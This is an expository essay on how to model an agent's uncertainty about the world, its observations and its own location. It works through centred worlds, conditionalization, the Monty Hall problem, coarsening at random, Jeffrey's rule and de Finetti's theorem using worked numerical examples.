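# Modelling an agent's uncertainty: over the world, over its observations, and over its own place in the world

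## Three things an agent can be uncertain about

Philosophers and decision theorists model an uncertain agent by assigning probabilities that represent how strongly it believes things. The modeller has to choose what these probabilities are about. They could be about the external world, such as whether a bridge is sound or has a crack. They could be about the agent's own observations, such as the next number to come up on a dial. Or they could be about the agent's own place in the world: where it is, what time it is, or which of several people it is. A person can be unsure of these things while knowing a great deal about everything else. In simple cases, the three approaches give such similar results that few people notice there is a choice. In harder cases, modellers who accept the same facts can arrive at different probabilities because they started from different lists of possibilities.

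A few terms recur throughout the subject. A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and it obeys the rules of probability. A *world state* is a way the external world might be, with no mark to show where in it the agent is. An *observation* is what reaches the agent through senses or instruments, whatever caused it, so a faulty gauge supplies observations as surely as a sound one. The usual rule for revising credences is *conditionalization*: after learning E, the new credence in a hypothesis H is the old credence in H given E. Written out,

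new credence in H = (old credence in H and E together) ÷ (old credence in E),

provided the old credence in E was above zero.

### One gauge, three lists of possibilities

A caretaker looks after a building that is either cold or warm, and his credence that it is cold is 0.2. The building has a gauge that gives the right reading 90% of the time, whether the building is cold or warm. The probabilities of each observation in each world state are called the *observation protocol*. The gauge now reads "cold". Before he looked, his credence that the building was cold and the gauge would read "cold" was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. His credence that the building was warm and the gauge would read "cold" was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. His total credence in a "cold" reading was therefore 0.26, and his new credence that the building is cold is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. This is well below 0.9 because the building was probably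 warm to begin with, and a fair share of "cold" readings come from warm buildings. If the gauge had read "warm", his credence that the building is cold would have dropped to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03.

A modeller could also leave the building out and assign credences only to readings: 0.26 to "cold" and 0.74 to "warm". Suppose the caretaker will check the gauge twice and its errors are independent of each other. There are four possible *observation histories*, or sequences of observations: "cold" twice (0.17), "cold" then "warm" (0.09), "warm" then "cold" (0.09), and "warm" twice (0.65). If the first reading is "cold", he conditionalizes, and his credence that the second will also be "cold" is 0.17/0.26, or about 0.65. The model with world states gives the same forecast. But the readings-only model doesn't include a credence that the building is cold, which the caretaker needs if he is worried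 about frozen pipes.

Now suppose there are two identical buildings, North and South, with a caretaker in each. Neither caretaker knows which building he is in, and both have the same memories and the same view of an identical gauge. Each building is cold with probability 0.2, independently of the other. If there were only one caretaker, his location would be part of a full description of the world, and his uncertainty about it would be ordinary uncertainty about the world. Because there are two, he could know that full description and still not know which caretaker he is. The possibilities are therefore *centred worlds*, each of which is a world state together with a marked individual and time, a possible "me, now". How an agent should divide credence among places within a world is contested, but we assume that this caretaker starts with a half for each building.

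| World state | In North: before he looks | In North: and his gauge reads "cold" | In South: before he looks | In South: and his gauge reads "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cold | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Only North cold | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Only South cold | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.072 |
| Neither cold | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 0.032 |

The "cold" columns add up to 0.26, as before. If he conditionalizes on his own gauge's reading, his credence that *this* building is cold is 0.18/0.26, again about 0.69. His credence that *North* is cold is only 0.116/0.26, about 0.45, because he may be looking at the other gauge. A single credence for "the building is cold" would conflate these two beliefs.

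The caretaker can also use facts about the world to work out where he is. Suppose his manager phones to say that North is cold and South is warm. Only the second row remains possible, and his "cold" reading now makes the probability that he is in North 0.9 (0.072 against 0.008). Then the manager adds that both gauges read "cold". Since his colleague sees the same reading, it no longer favours either building, and his credence that he is in North falls back to a half. He now knows every fact about the world that the model contains, but he is as unsure which building he is in as when he started. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, calls using knowledge of one's position to work out what the world is like the "cartographer" mode, and using knowledge of the world to work out one's position the "pathfinder" mode.

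### Why knowing the world can leave out who one is

The caretaker's predicament is a version of a problem that two philosophers made famous in the same year. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. When he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, he stopped to straighten it. He stopped because he had come to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess", and Perry claims that replacing the "I" with any other term spoils this explanation. "The shopper with the torn sack is making a mess" fails because he had believed that all along. "John Perry is making a mess" fails because that belief would stop him only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

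Perry argues that the "I" in his belief that he is making a mess can't be replaced by a description of himself, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi". Believing that this philosopher is making a mess would stop him only if he also believed "I am that philosopher", which brings the "I" back in. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, in which case the description wouldn't fit him, but he would still be right that he was making a mess. A belief directly about the man, under no description at all, wouldn't explain why he stops either. Suppose there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle and Perry mistakes his reflection for another shopper. He then believes, of the man who is making the mess, that this man is making it, but he pushes his cart faster instead of stopping.

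Time raises the same difficulty. Perry's professor knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, sits still in his office, and at noon gets up. That belief can't explain why he moves when he does, since he has had it for hours. He gets up because he comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*.

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) gives an extreme case of the problem. Two gods know exactly which world they inhabit, so they know every truth about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis argued that if this is possible, the knowledge each god lacks cannot be about the world. A god who learned that he was the one on the tallest mountain would learn something new without ruling out any more possible worlds.

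A sceptic can doubt that this condition is ever met, since most people, even lost ones, can single themselves out by some description that fits nobody else, and a fact about whoever fits it will then tell them what they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) concedes that cases of pure ignorance have to be very strange to block every such description, which is why the example needed a second caretaker, and that it is natural to wonder how far to trust our intuitions about them. An earlier example of Perry's uses a difference in behaviour instead, and is less exotic. A bear attacks one of two hikers while the other looks on. They agree completely about who is under attack, yet the victim curls up in a ball and the onlooker runs for help, which is hard to explain except by a difference in what they believe about themselves. This seems to support the general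 point better, since it requires only that the two hikers agree about what is happening.

### Contents or belief states

Philosophers often treat a belief as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Lewis kept this picture but made the possibilities finer. For him, the content of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to themselves, or equivalently a set of centred worlds, which the modern literature usually writes as triples of a world, a time and an individual. Lewis found the idea of centred worlds in W. V. Quine, who imagined a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one safe on a roof and one in the dog's jaws. Whether the cat wants or fears such a world depends on which of the two it is, so Quine marked one of them with a point in space and time.

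The older kind of belief is a special case. In the caretaker's table, "North is cold" covers whole rows, because if it is true for one caretaker in a world, it is true for the other. "This building is cold" covers one caretaker's cell in the second row and the other's in the third, so it can be true for one caretaker and false for the other in the same world.

Lewis held that decision theory has to change "very little" if its possibilities are centred. Credences and values attach to these smaller possibilities, and the rest of the theory stays the same. He illustrated this with Lingens, an amnesiac of Perry's who is lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford, where the way out is down, and one in Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four sorts of world, and Lingens may be either man, which makes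 eight possibilities. If both go down, the Stanford man gets out and the Widener man does not. The outcome for Lingens in that world depends on which man he is, so he can't deliberate sensibly unless his beliefs distinguish the two possibilities. Milano also finds that probability theory needs no special technical changes to cover centred possibilities. The one difficulty she sees is with conditionalization, and it is serious, because an agent can learn for certain that it is noon and should stop believing it a minute later.

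Perry drew a different conclusion from the same cases. He kept the existing account of what people believe, but distinguished what a person believes from the *belief state* the person is in, which is roughly the way he believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, and we can expect them all to look in their carts. But each believes something different. Perry believes that Perry is making a mess, and another shopper believes it of herself. If both caretakers come to think "this building is cold", Perry would say that they are in the same belief state but believe different things, one about North and the other about South. Lewis would say that they believe the same thing, which may be true of one man and false of the other.

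Lewis thought Perry's scheme worked as well as his own but was needlessly complicated. Perry's scheme does make it easier to describe agreement between people. Suppose a madman called Heimson thinks he is David Hume and convinces his psychiatrist. In one sense the two now agree, although the psychiatrist doesn't think that he himself is Hume. Perry's account captures this directly, since both ascribe the same thing to the same man, whereas Lewis has to build the agreement out of what each man believes about himself. Lewis's version is more convenient for assigning credences, because it already lays out the centred possibilities as a space, and probabilities can be assigned directly to it.

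### Stalnaker's objection

Robert Stalnaker's objection also starts from agreement between people. Stalnaker (2011) argues that accounts like Lewis's make it hard to understand how people communicate information about where and who they are. If one caretaker telephones the other and says "this building is cold", the listener should not adopt that belief unchanged, because he would then believe that his own building is cold. Stalnaker prefers an account in which speaker and listener share one belief about the world. *Stalnaker on self-location II*, a blog post on his later work, quotes his 2008 book *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* for the claim that whenever people have a view about their own position, they thereby have a view "about what world one is in". He does use centred worlds, and Ninan, in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, describes him as having come to accept a modified version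 of the theory. But for Stalnaker the centre only links a believer to the worlds he thinks he may be in, and carries no further information that he could have or lack.

On this view, the lost caretaker doesn't know whether the thought he is now having is taking place in North or in South. His colleague's thought may be exactly like it, but the two thoughts are separate events, and where each one occurs is a fact about the world. A god who knew every fact of this kind would know which mountain he was on, so the situation in Lewis's story is impossible.

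Lewis anticipated this sort of reply. Suppose, he said, that there is a second world just like the gods' own except that the gods have traded places. One might then say that a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know which of the two worlds is his. But even if he is told which world is his, that world still contains two mountains, and for all he knows he could be on either. The blog post adds a difficulty about agents who have not learned anything yet. If all ignorance is about the world, then even such an agent must be certain where it is, conditional on any complete description of the world, and the post calls this "plain wrong". Stalnaker can say that nobody was ever in that condition, but Bayesians can't easily dismiss the case, because they build their theory of evidence on conditionalization and routinely start from the credences of an agent with no evidence. A further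 difficulty is about action. Suppose you and I want to meet, and we both know that to do so I must turn left and you must turn right. Our beliefs about the world match and so do our desires, yet we rightly do different things. Stalnaker's links may account for that, but the post's objection is that he never explains how.

The worry about communication seems less damaging than Stalnaker supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies on which a listener adjusts the speaker's belief to his own position instead of copying it. The second caretaker comes to believe that the man on the telephone is in a cold building, which is what he was meant to learn. Weber's *Indexical Beliefs and Communication* argues that Stalnaker's proposal fails. Still, a follower of Stalnaker could apparently keep the caretaker's table and every number in it, and read the eight cells as eight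 worlds that differ in where this one thought occurs. The dispute matters when we ask how to divide credence among places *within* a world, because on Stalnaker's view there is never any credence to divide in this way.

The modeller first has to decide what the agent has learned, which depends on both what the agent observed and how the observation reached it. The next choice is whether to include hidden states of the world or use only observations. If several people or moments could be "me, now", the modeller has to divide the agent's credence among them and revise it as time passes. A detailed model of a world also needs to specify which events in it produce the agent's observations. The modeller then has to account for the agent's own actions, which the agent chooses but which are also evidence about the world it is in. Finally, the modeller has to decide how the agent should choose when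 it may face the same decision more than once and can't tell which occasion this is.

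## Decide what the agent has learned

To conditionalize on E, the modeller first has to say what E is. E may need to include more than what the agent has found out about the world. An agent who hears a true report learns both that the report is true and that someone or something delivered it, and the second fact can matter as much as the first. The caretaker had to keep these facts apart because his gauge makes mistakes. In the best-known probability puzzles, people who ignore how the report came about get the wrong answer even though nobody lies or makes a mistake.

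### Monty Hall

A contestant on a game show picks door 1 of three. A car is behind one door, with probability 1/3 for each, and goats are behind the other two. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens door 3, shows a goat, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 2.

Switching wins the car whenever her first pick was wrong, which has probability 2/3. But if she considers only the doors, she rules out door 3, gives the other two a credence of 1/2 each because they were equally likely to begin with, and sees no reason to switch.

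We can see which argument is right by adding the host's behaviour to the model. We assume that he always opens a door the contestant didn't pick and always shows a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and he opens door 3 with probability *p*.

| Car is behind | Credence before | Chance that he opens door 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
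| Door 1 | 1/3 | p | p/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Her new credence in door 1 is p/3 divided by the total of the last column, which comes to

p/(1 + p).

If the host picks at random when he has a choice, *p* is 1/2 and her credence in door 1 is 1/3, so she should switch. The answer 1/2 is correct only if *p* is 1, meaning the host opens door 3 whenever he can. But if that host opened door 2, she could be certain that the car was behind door 3. So no value of *p* makes the doors-only calculation correct for both of the doors he might open. If she is unsure about *p*, she can put its average value into the formula. The result is never above 1/2, so she can't do worse on average by switching.

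The three-prisoners puzzle has the same structure and gives another way to see the mistake. Two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will be executed. Prisoner *a* doesn't know which two, so his credence that he will die is 2/3. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If he thinks only about which prisoner will be spared, either name leaves two equal possibilities, and his credence that he will die falls to 1/2. But he knew he would hear one of the two names, so if either would lower his credence to 1/2, it should have been 1/2 before he asked. If every possible report would move a credence in the same direction, the modeller has left something out.

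### When the content of a report is enough

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), call the list of doors the *naive space*. The *sophisticated space* also includes everything the agent might have seen or heard, and how likely each observation is in each world state. Conditionalizing in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but the naive space is smaller and easier to work with. They ask when an agent can safely use the naive space.

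Statisticians already had a condition for this, *coarsening at random*. Suppose an agent hears, truly, that the world state is somewhere in a set U. The naive calculation is correct for this report if

chance of hearing "U" in state w = chance of hearing "U" in state w′,

for every pair of states w and w′ in U that had a credence above zero. If the chances are all equal, they multiply every remaining credence by the same number, and that number cancels when the agent divides by the total. In Monty Hall, the chances of seeing door 3 opened are *p* and 1, so they are equal only when *p* is 1.

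The condition is guaranteed to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if no two possible reports can both be true. A host who announced either "door 1" or "not door 1" would satisfy it. If there are only two reports and they overlap, the condition can't hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In a state where only the first report is true, the agent is certain to hear it, so the condition requires that she also be certain to hear it in the overlap. She then never hears the second report in the overlap, which violates the condition for that report if she can hear it anywhere else.

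*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a die. Someone rolls it out of sight and says either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, both statements are true, and the speaker picks one at random. Suppose you hear "{1, 2, 3, 4}". A 1 or 2 always leads to this statement, but a 3 or 4 does so only half of the time, so the correct credences are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. These match the frequencies you would find over many rounds in which the speaker makes this statement. The naive calculation instead gives each of the four numbers 1/4.

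With three possible reports, the condition can also hold in a few special cases. In one of them, exactly two of the three reports are true in each state, and the speaker chooses between these two with equal probability. A small change to Monty Hall gives an example. Suppose the host opens a door before the contestant has picked one. Wherever the car is, he can open either of two goat doors, and he chooses at random. If he opens door 3, doors 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/2. In the usual game, the two remaining doors are not equally likely, because the host is not allowed to open the door the contestant picked.

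The condition rarely holds, but statisticians use it often because, as Grünwald and Halpern explain, some of the special cases where it does hold are common in statistical work. In one, the choice of instrument doesn't depend on the state of the world, and no two possible readings of the same instrument overlap. Another is missing data. In a drug trial, for example, researchers measure every patient who stays to the end and learn nothing about those who drop out. If dropping out has nothing to do with how well the drug worked, they can ignore the dropouts.

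The researchers can't tell from the data whether this is so. Suppose half of all patients improve, and 10% of those who improve drop out, compared with 50% of those who don't. Of every 100 patients, 45 finish the trial improved, 25 finish it without improvement, and 30 drop out. Among those who finish, 64% have improved. But the researchers would expect the same numbers if 64% of all patients improved and 30% dropped out at random. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that when there are finitely many possible observations, the observations alone can never rule out coarsening at random. The researchers need other information about why people left.

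The sophisticated space can be very large. A model of which of 100 people have a disease has 2^100 world states even without the reports. Sometimes the modeller can't list the reports in advance. In a puzzle by Bas van Fraassen, a soldier called Judy Benjamin is lost in an area of four equal quadrants, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters tells her that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters quadrant. One popular rule picks the probabilities that fit the message and are closest to her old ones, measured by relative entropy. This raises her credence that she is in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53, and any odds except 1 to 1 would also have raised it. That is hard to accept, since the message was only about what holds if she is in Red territory. Grünwald and Halpern prefer an answer that leaves Blue at 0.5. An earlier paper by Grove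 and Halpern derived that answer from a sophisticated space, but Judy could hardly have written down that space before she heard the message.

Grünwald and Halpern also point out that people often ignore extra information of this kind, and that in many situations ignoring it works better than updating on it naively. Prisoner *a* would be better off ignoring the name he hears. If the jailer chooses at random whenever he has a choice, the correct credence after hearing a name is still 2/3.

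### Updating on having learned something

The contestant who gets Monty Hall right conditionalizes on the host having shown her a goat behind door 3, rather than on there being a goat there. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) argues for the general rule that an agent who learns P should conditionalize on the proposition that she learned P.

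Her argument starts from a well-known defence of ordinary conditionalization. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, treat an update rule as a plan that an agent chooses in advance, and ask which plan she should expect to leave her with the best credences. In the version Schoenfield discusses, the best credences are the most accurate, meaning the closest to 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. The measure of accuracy has to be *strictly proper*, which means that an agent always expects her own credences to score better than any others. Squared error is the usual example, with lower scores being better. Given such a measure, conditionalization is the plan with the highest expected accuracy.

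Schoenfield shows that this result depends on two assumptions. The propositions the agent might learn must form a *partition*, so that exactly one of them is true, and she must be certain that whatever she learns is true. Together, these mean she is certain, for each P she might learn, that P is true if and only if she learns it. In Schoenfield's counterexample, a person about to turn on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, and nothing else, but it could also be raining there without her learning it.

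Suppose her credence in rain is 0.4. If it is raining, she has a 50% chance of learning so from the radio, and if it is dry, she will learn nothing. If she learns that it is raining, both rules raise her credence to 1. If the radio doesn't mention Singapore, ordinary conditionalization leaves her credence at 0.4, because she has learned nothing. Under Schoenfield's rule, she instead conditionalizes on the fact that she learned nothing. The probability that it is raining and she learns nothing is 0.2, and the probability that it is dry and she learns nothing is 0.6, so her credence in rain falls to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

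We can compare the two plans before she turns on the radio. If she plans to stay at 0.4, her expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.168. If she plans to move to 0.25, it is 0.2 × 0.75² + 0.6 × 0.25², or 0.150, so the second plan is better. Schoenfield proves that conditionalizing on what one has learned is the best plan in general. Schoenfield's rule agrees with the ordinary one when the two assumptions hold.

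Schoenfield argues that if accuracy decides which update rules are rational, an agent who learns P must become certain that she has learned P. She doesn't defend the premise about accuracy. The consequence is contentious, because some philosophers deny that people are always in a position to know such things about themselves.

One could also try to save the old rule by being stricter about what people learn. Perhaps the listener always learns that she has had an experience as of hearing a report of rain in Singapore, rather than simply that it is raining there. If she can't have such an experience without learning that she has, the assumptions hold after all. Schoenfield thinks this asks too much. A listener might hear a reporter's British accent and the pause before "Singapore" without noticing either. Small children seem to learn things about the world before they have any concept of experience.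 If they can, it is hard to see why an adult should be certain that she never will.

### Experiences or facts about the world

*Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) offers some support for the strict view. Schwarz looks through a window at the rain and asks what he can rule out. What looks like rain could be a setup for a film scene, and the stream in the street could be vodka. These possibilities are outlandish, but if he had taken them seriously beforehand, the view from his window wouldn't exclude them. This suggests that he learned only how things look.

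Timothy Williamson takes the opposite view in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), arguing that a person's evidence is what they know. Someone who sees ordinary rain usually knows that it is raining, so that fact is part of their evidence. Someone who sees a film crew's artificial rain on a dry day can't know that it is raining, because it isn't, so they have less evidence even if the view is exactly the same.

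Suppose each viewer's credence in rain was 0.3, that it always looks like rain when it is raining, and that there is a 1% chance of film rain on a dry day. If the evidence is only that it looks like rain, both viewers' new credence in rain is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.007), or about 0.98. On Williamson's view, the viewer of film rain may still have a credence of 0.98, but the viewer of real rain has a credence of 1.

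This fits how people talk about evidence. A chemist cites the colour of the litmus paper, not her experience of it. It also avoids positing facts about experience that nobody can miss or get wrong. The drawback is that the two viewers should have different credences, although neither can tell which of them she is.

Adding Schoenfield's rule makes the problem worse. In this model, a person who sees real rain learns that it is raining, so she learns *only* that it looks like rain when the rain is fake. A victim of this perfect trick who conditionalized on having learned only that would become certain that it was dry, using a fact about her evidence that she had no way of noticing. Williamson can refuse this step, because he denies that we can always tell what our evidence is. But then her evidence can't be the input to a rule that she is able to follow. For a modeller who wants to write down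 such a rule, this seems to be a good reason to start from something that is the same whether the rain is real or fake, though it does not refute Williamson's account of what a person's evidence supports.

### Jeffrey's rule

Richard Jeffrey disliked the idea that learning has to begin with a proposition that becomes certain. His best-known example, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. In the version that Schwarz tells, a person glimpses a tablecloth in a poorly lit room and comes away with a credence of 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. There may be no proposition about the light or about her own experience that she has become certain of. The glimpse has simply changed these two credences, and her other beliefs have to follow. Jeffrey's rule for this is

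new credence in A = (old credence in A given green × 0.6) + (old credence in A given blue × 0.4).

Suppose the household usually brings out the green cloth for visitors, so her credence that visitors are coming is 0.9 given a green cloth and 0.2 given a blue one. If she thought the colours equally likely before the glimpse, her credence in visitors was 0.55. Now that her credence is 0.6 in green and 0.4 in blue, her credence in visitors is (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.62. If she had become certain that the cloth was green, it would be 0.9. The ordinary rule is the special case in which one colour gets a credence of 1.

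The rule doesn't determine the 0.6. Rudolf Carnap raised this problem with Jeffrey in letters in 1957 and said that he had given up a similar idea because he couldn't solve it. The experience alone can't determine the number, because if you already know that most of the tablecloths in the house are blue, the same glimpse should leave you less confident that this one is green. Schwarz adds a case in which a first glimpse raises your credence in green from 0.3 to 0.6, and you then look again from the same spot in the same light. The second glimpse should change very little, because it is just like the first, while a glimpse from a different angle might change a lot. But your credences about the colour of the cloth don't include what the first glimpse was like, so they can't determine how much weight the second deserves.

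### Doubts about the lighting

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the glimpse changes only how likely each colour is. Credences *given* each colour stay the same, a property known as *rigidity*. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) that this makes the rule unable to handle later doubts. For example, you might see what appears to be a red jellybean, and then notice that the lights appear to be tinted red. Your confidence that the jellybean is red should fall back to where it started, and it should end up there whether you saw the jellybean or the lights first.

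Weisberg first shows that ordinary conditionalization has trouble with this. If you always respond to the red appearance by conditionalizing on "the jellybean is red", you become certain of it even when you already know about the lights. If you conditionalize on "it is red" when you have no doubts about the lighting, and on "it looks red" when you do, the order matters, because seeing the jellybean before learning about the lights leaves you certain that it is red. Weisberg also rejects conditionalizing on "it looks red" in every case, because he thinks you should doubt even that if a neurology laboratory phones to say that you are a poor judge of your own colour experiences.

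To see what happens to Jeffrey's rule, suppose the agent has credence 0.2 that the jellybean is red and, independently, credence 0.1 that the lights are tinted. A red jellybean looks red in either light, and a jellybean of another colour looks red only in tinted light.

| Jellybean and light | Credence before | Chance that it looks red | Credence after conditionalizing on the look | Credence after Jeffrey's rule on "red" and "not red" |
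|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, ordinary light | 0.18 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Red, tinted light | 0.02 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Not red, ordinary light | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.257 |
| Not red, tinted light | 0.08 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.029 |

Both methods give a credence of 0.71 that the jellybean is red. But in the fourth column, the credence in tinted lights also rises from 0.1 to 0.36, because tinted lights could explain why the jellybean looks red. If you then learn that the lights are tinted, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the credence in a red jellybean drops back to 0.2 (0.071/0.357). In the last column, the credence in tinted lights is still 0.1, and learning that they are tinted leaves your credence in a red jellybean at 0.71, because colour and lighting were independent before you looked and rigidity has kept them independent.

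Grünwald and Halpern explain where this goes wrong. They prove a version of the coarsening condition for Jeffrey's rule, under which the experience has to be equally likely in every state within each group that the rule uses. The "not red" group violates this condition because it combines a state in which the jellybean is certain to look red with one in which it can't look red.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects to Weisberg on similar grounds. He says that Weisberg applies the rule to a partition for which rigidity clearly fails, and that later doubts cause no difficulty with an appropriate partition. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that Jeffrey's rule has a problem. Gallow accepts that there is one. He thinks it arises because neither rule covers evidence whose meaning depends on which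 theory is true, and he proposes a new rule that does.

Wagner seems to be right about the jellybean. If you apply Jeffrey's rule to all four rows, with the figures in the fourth column as the new credences, you get the right answer when you learn about the lights. But those figures came from the chances in the third column, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't supply them. A person who has only the rule and the experience faces Carnap's problem again, and now has to find four numbers instead of two. She needs more rows if she also takes the call from the neurology laboratory seriously.

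### Schwarz's extra dimension

Schwarz asks how to build a robot that learns from a camera. A small cube nearby and a larger one further away can produce the same signal, so the designer shouldn't make the robot certain of either when the signal arrives. The signal also shouldn't set the robot's credences to fixed values, because that would erase whatever the robot had already learned about cubes. The designer can usefully specify instead the probability of each signal given each state of the environment. This is an observation protocol, and the robot can combine it with its existing credences by the same calculation as the caretaker's.

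Schwarz then has the robot assign probabilities to the signals themselves, so that it can also learn how well its camera works. The robot doesn't need to know any electrochemistry, because each signal gets its own label, which could be just "A" or "B". When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of that signal's label. Schwarz calls these labels *imaginary propositions*, by analogy with imaginary numbers, and calls ordinary propositions *real*. A possibility in the model is a world state together with a label. He compares this to a centred world, which adds a person and a time to a world state.

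Suppose the robot gives a tablecloth a credence of 1/3 each for red, green and blue. It expects a signal with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green, and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the signal arrives, its credences become 1/4 for red, 1/2 for green and 1/4 for blue. The change in its beliefs about the cloth fits Jeffrey's rule, but here the new credences are calculated from the old ones and the probabilities of the signal.

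The robot can also give a high probability to getting the same signal when it looks again from the same position, whatever the colour, so the second signal barely changes its beliefs. If it wrongly treated the second look as an independent test with the same chances, its credence in green would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

Schwarz's view does concede something to the old idea that knowledge rests on something certain, but he replies that the certainty doesn't concern anything that could be false. A label makes no claim about the world or about the robot's experiences. A label's probabilities record how the robot would revise its beliefs if the signal came. This also appears to answer Schoenfield's worry about children, who could have such labels without any concept of experience. If each signal has its own label, the robot becomes certain of a label exactly when its signal arrives, and in that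 situation Schoenfield's rule and ordinary conditionalization agree.

The proposal depends heavily on the robot's starting probabilities. The formal model allows starting probabilities that would make the sight of red litmus paper strong evidence that the paper was blue. Schwarz accepts that starting probabilities must be constrained further, but leaves open where the constraints come from. Exact calculation is also far too slow for a realistic robot or brain, so he suggests that a sensory system might first work out a single best guess about the environment and pass it on as the input for everything else. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer even to people who know they are equal, as we would expect if the system that makes the guess can't use that knowledge. If the sensory system works this way, the agent needs to treat its guess as another report and know how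 often such guesses are wrong.

### A test for the modeller

For any piece of evidence, the modeller can ask whether the same report could have come about in another way, and with what probability. Other ways include every world state that fits the report, every fault or trick that could have produced it, and whatever led the speaker to say this instead of something else. If the report was equally likely in all of the remaining states, the agent can conditionalize on its content. If not, the model has to include the different probabilities. If nobody knows them, the modeller can try a range and see whether the conclusion changes. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes rules for cases in which the naive calculation fails and the mechanism behind the report is unknown.

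In the Monty Hall problem, what the contestant learns from seeing a goat behind door 3 depends on how the host behaves. Suppose she picks door 1, and the host, who has forgotten where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 at random and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. The chance of this was 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so her credence in door 1 really should be 1/2. Now suppose instead that the host offers a switch only to contestants who have picked the car. If he offers her one, her credence in door 1 should be 1, and switching is certain to lose.

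If she knows that the host is either the ordinary one or the mean one, and that both choose at random when they have a choice of goat doors, she can also model her uncertainty about which host he is. Let *q* be her credence, before he opens a door, that he is the ordinary host. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 with probability 1/2, whichever host he is. If the car is behind door 2, only the ordinary host would open door 3, so the probability is *q*. She should switch if *q* is more than 1/2.

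## Choose between hidden states and observations alone

The contestant who wasn't sure which host she faced got her answer by adding the host's type to her model, although she could never see it. She was using a *hidden-state model*, which has credences over world states that the agent doesn't observe directly, together with an observation protocol. The contestant sees only doors and the caretaker sees only a gauge, so a modeller could instead use an *observational model*, which gives a probability to every observation history and to nothing else.

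### From states to observations, but not back

A hidden-state model always fixes an observational one. The modeller adds up over the world states:

probability of a history = sum over all states of (credence in the state × chance of the history in that state).

For the caretaker, two "cold" readings have probability 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17. The same calculation gives the probability of a history of any length.

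The probabilities of the observations don't determine the hidden-state model. Suppose another caretaker thinks the building is cold with probability 0.8 and that the gauge is wired the wrong way round, so that it reads "cold" 10% of the time in a cold building and 90% of the time in a warm one. He also gives two "cold" readings a probability of 0.17. The two men assign the same probability to every sequence of readings, because the second has only swapped the names of the two states. Yet after one "cold" reading, the first man thinks the building is cold with probability 0.69 and the second with probability 0.31. No number of readings will settle which of them is right, so they would need another kind of observation, such as feeling the radiator.

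Other models give the same probabilities for early readings but different ones later. A third caretaker might believe that the gauge has no connection to the building. He thinks its first reading is "cold" with probability 0.26, and that each later reading depends only on the one before, with a 0.65 chance of "cold" after "cold" and 0.12 after "warm". His probabilities for the first two readings match the others'. But after two "cold" readings, he gives a third "cold" a probability of 0.65, while the first two men give it 0.86, so we could use a long record to tell his model apart from theirs.

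### De Finetti's theorem

Two hidden-state models that agree about every history make the same forecasts. This is the main attraction of observational models, and the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti made the idea precise in the 1930s. Someone who tosses a bent coin will usually say that it has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. De Finetti didn't believe in objective chances, and he wanted to explain this way of talking using only the person's credences about the tosses.

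Her credences are *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence of results depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, whatever their order. De Finetti proved that if her credences over an endless series of tosses are exchangeable, there is exactly one way of spreading probability over the possible chances θ, from 0 to 1, for which

probability of a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses = average of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k).

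She therefore bets exactly as if she were uncertain about an unknown chance, whether she believes in one or not.

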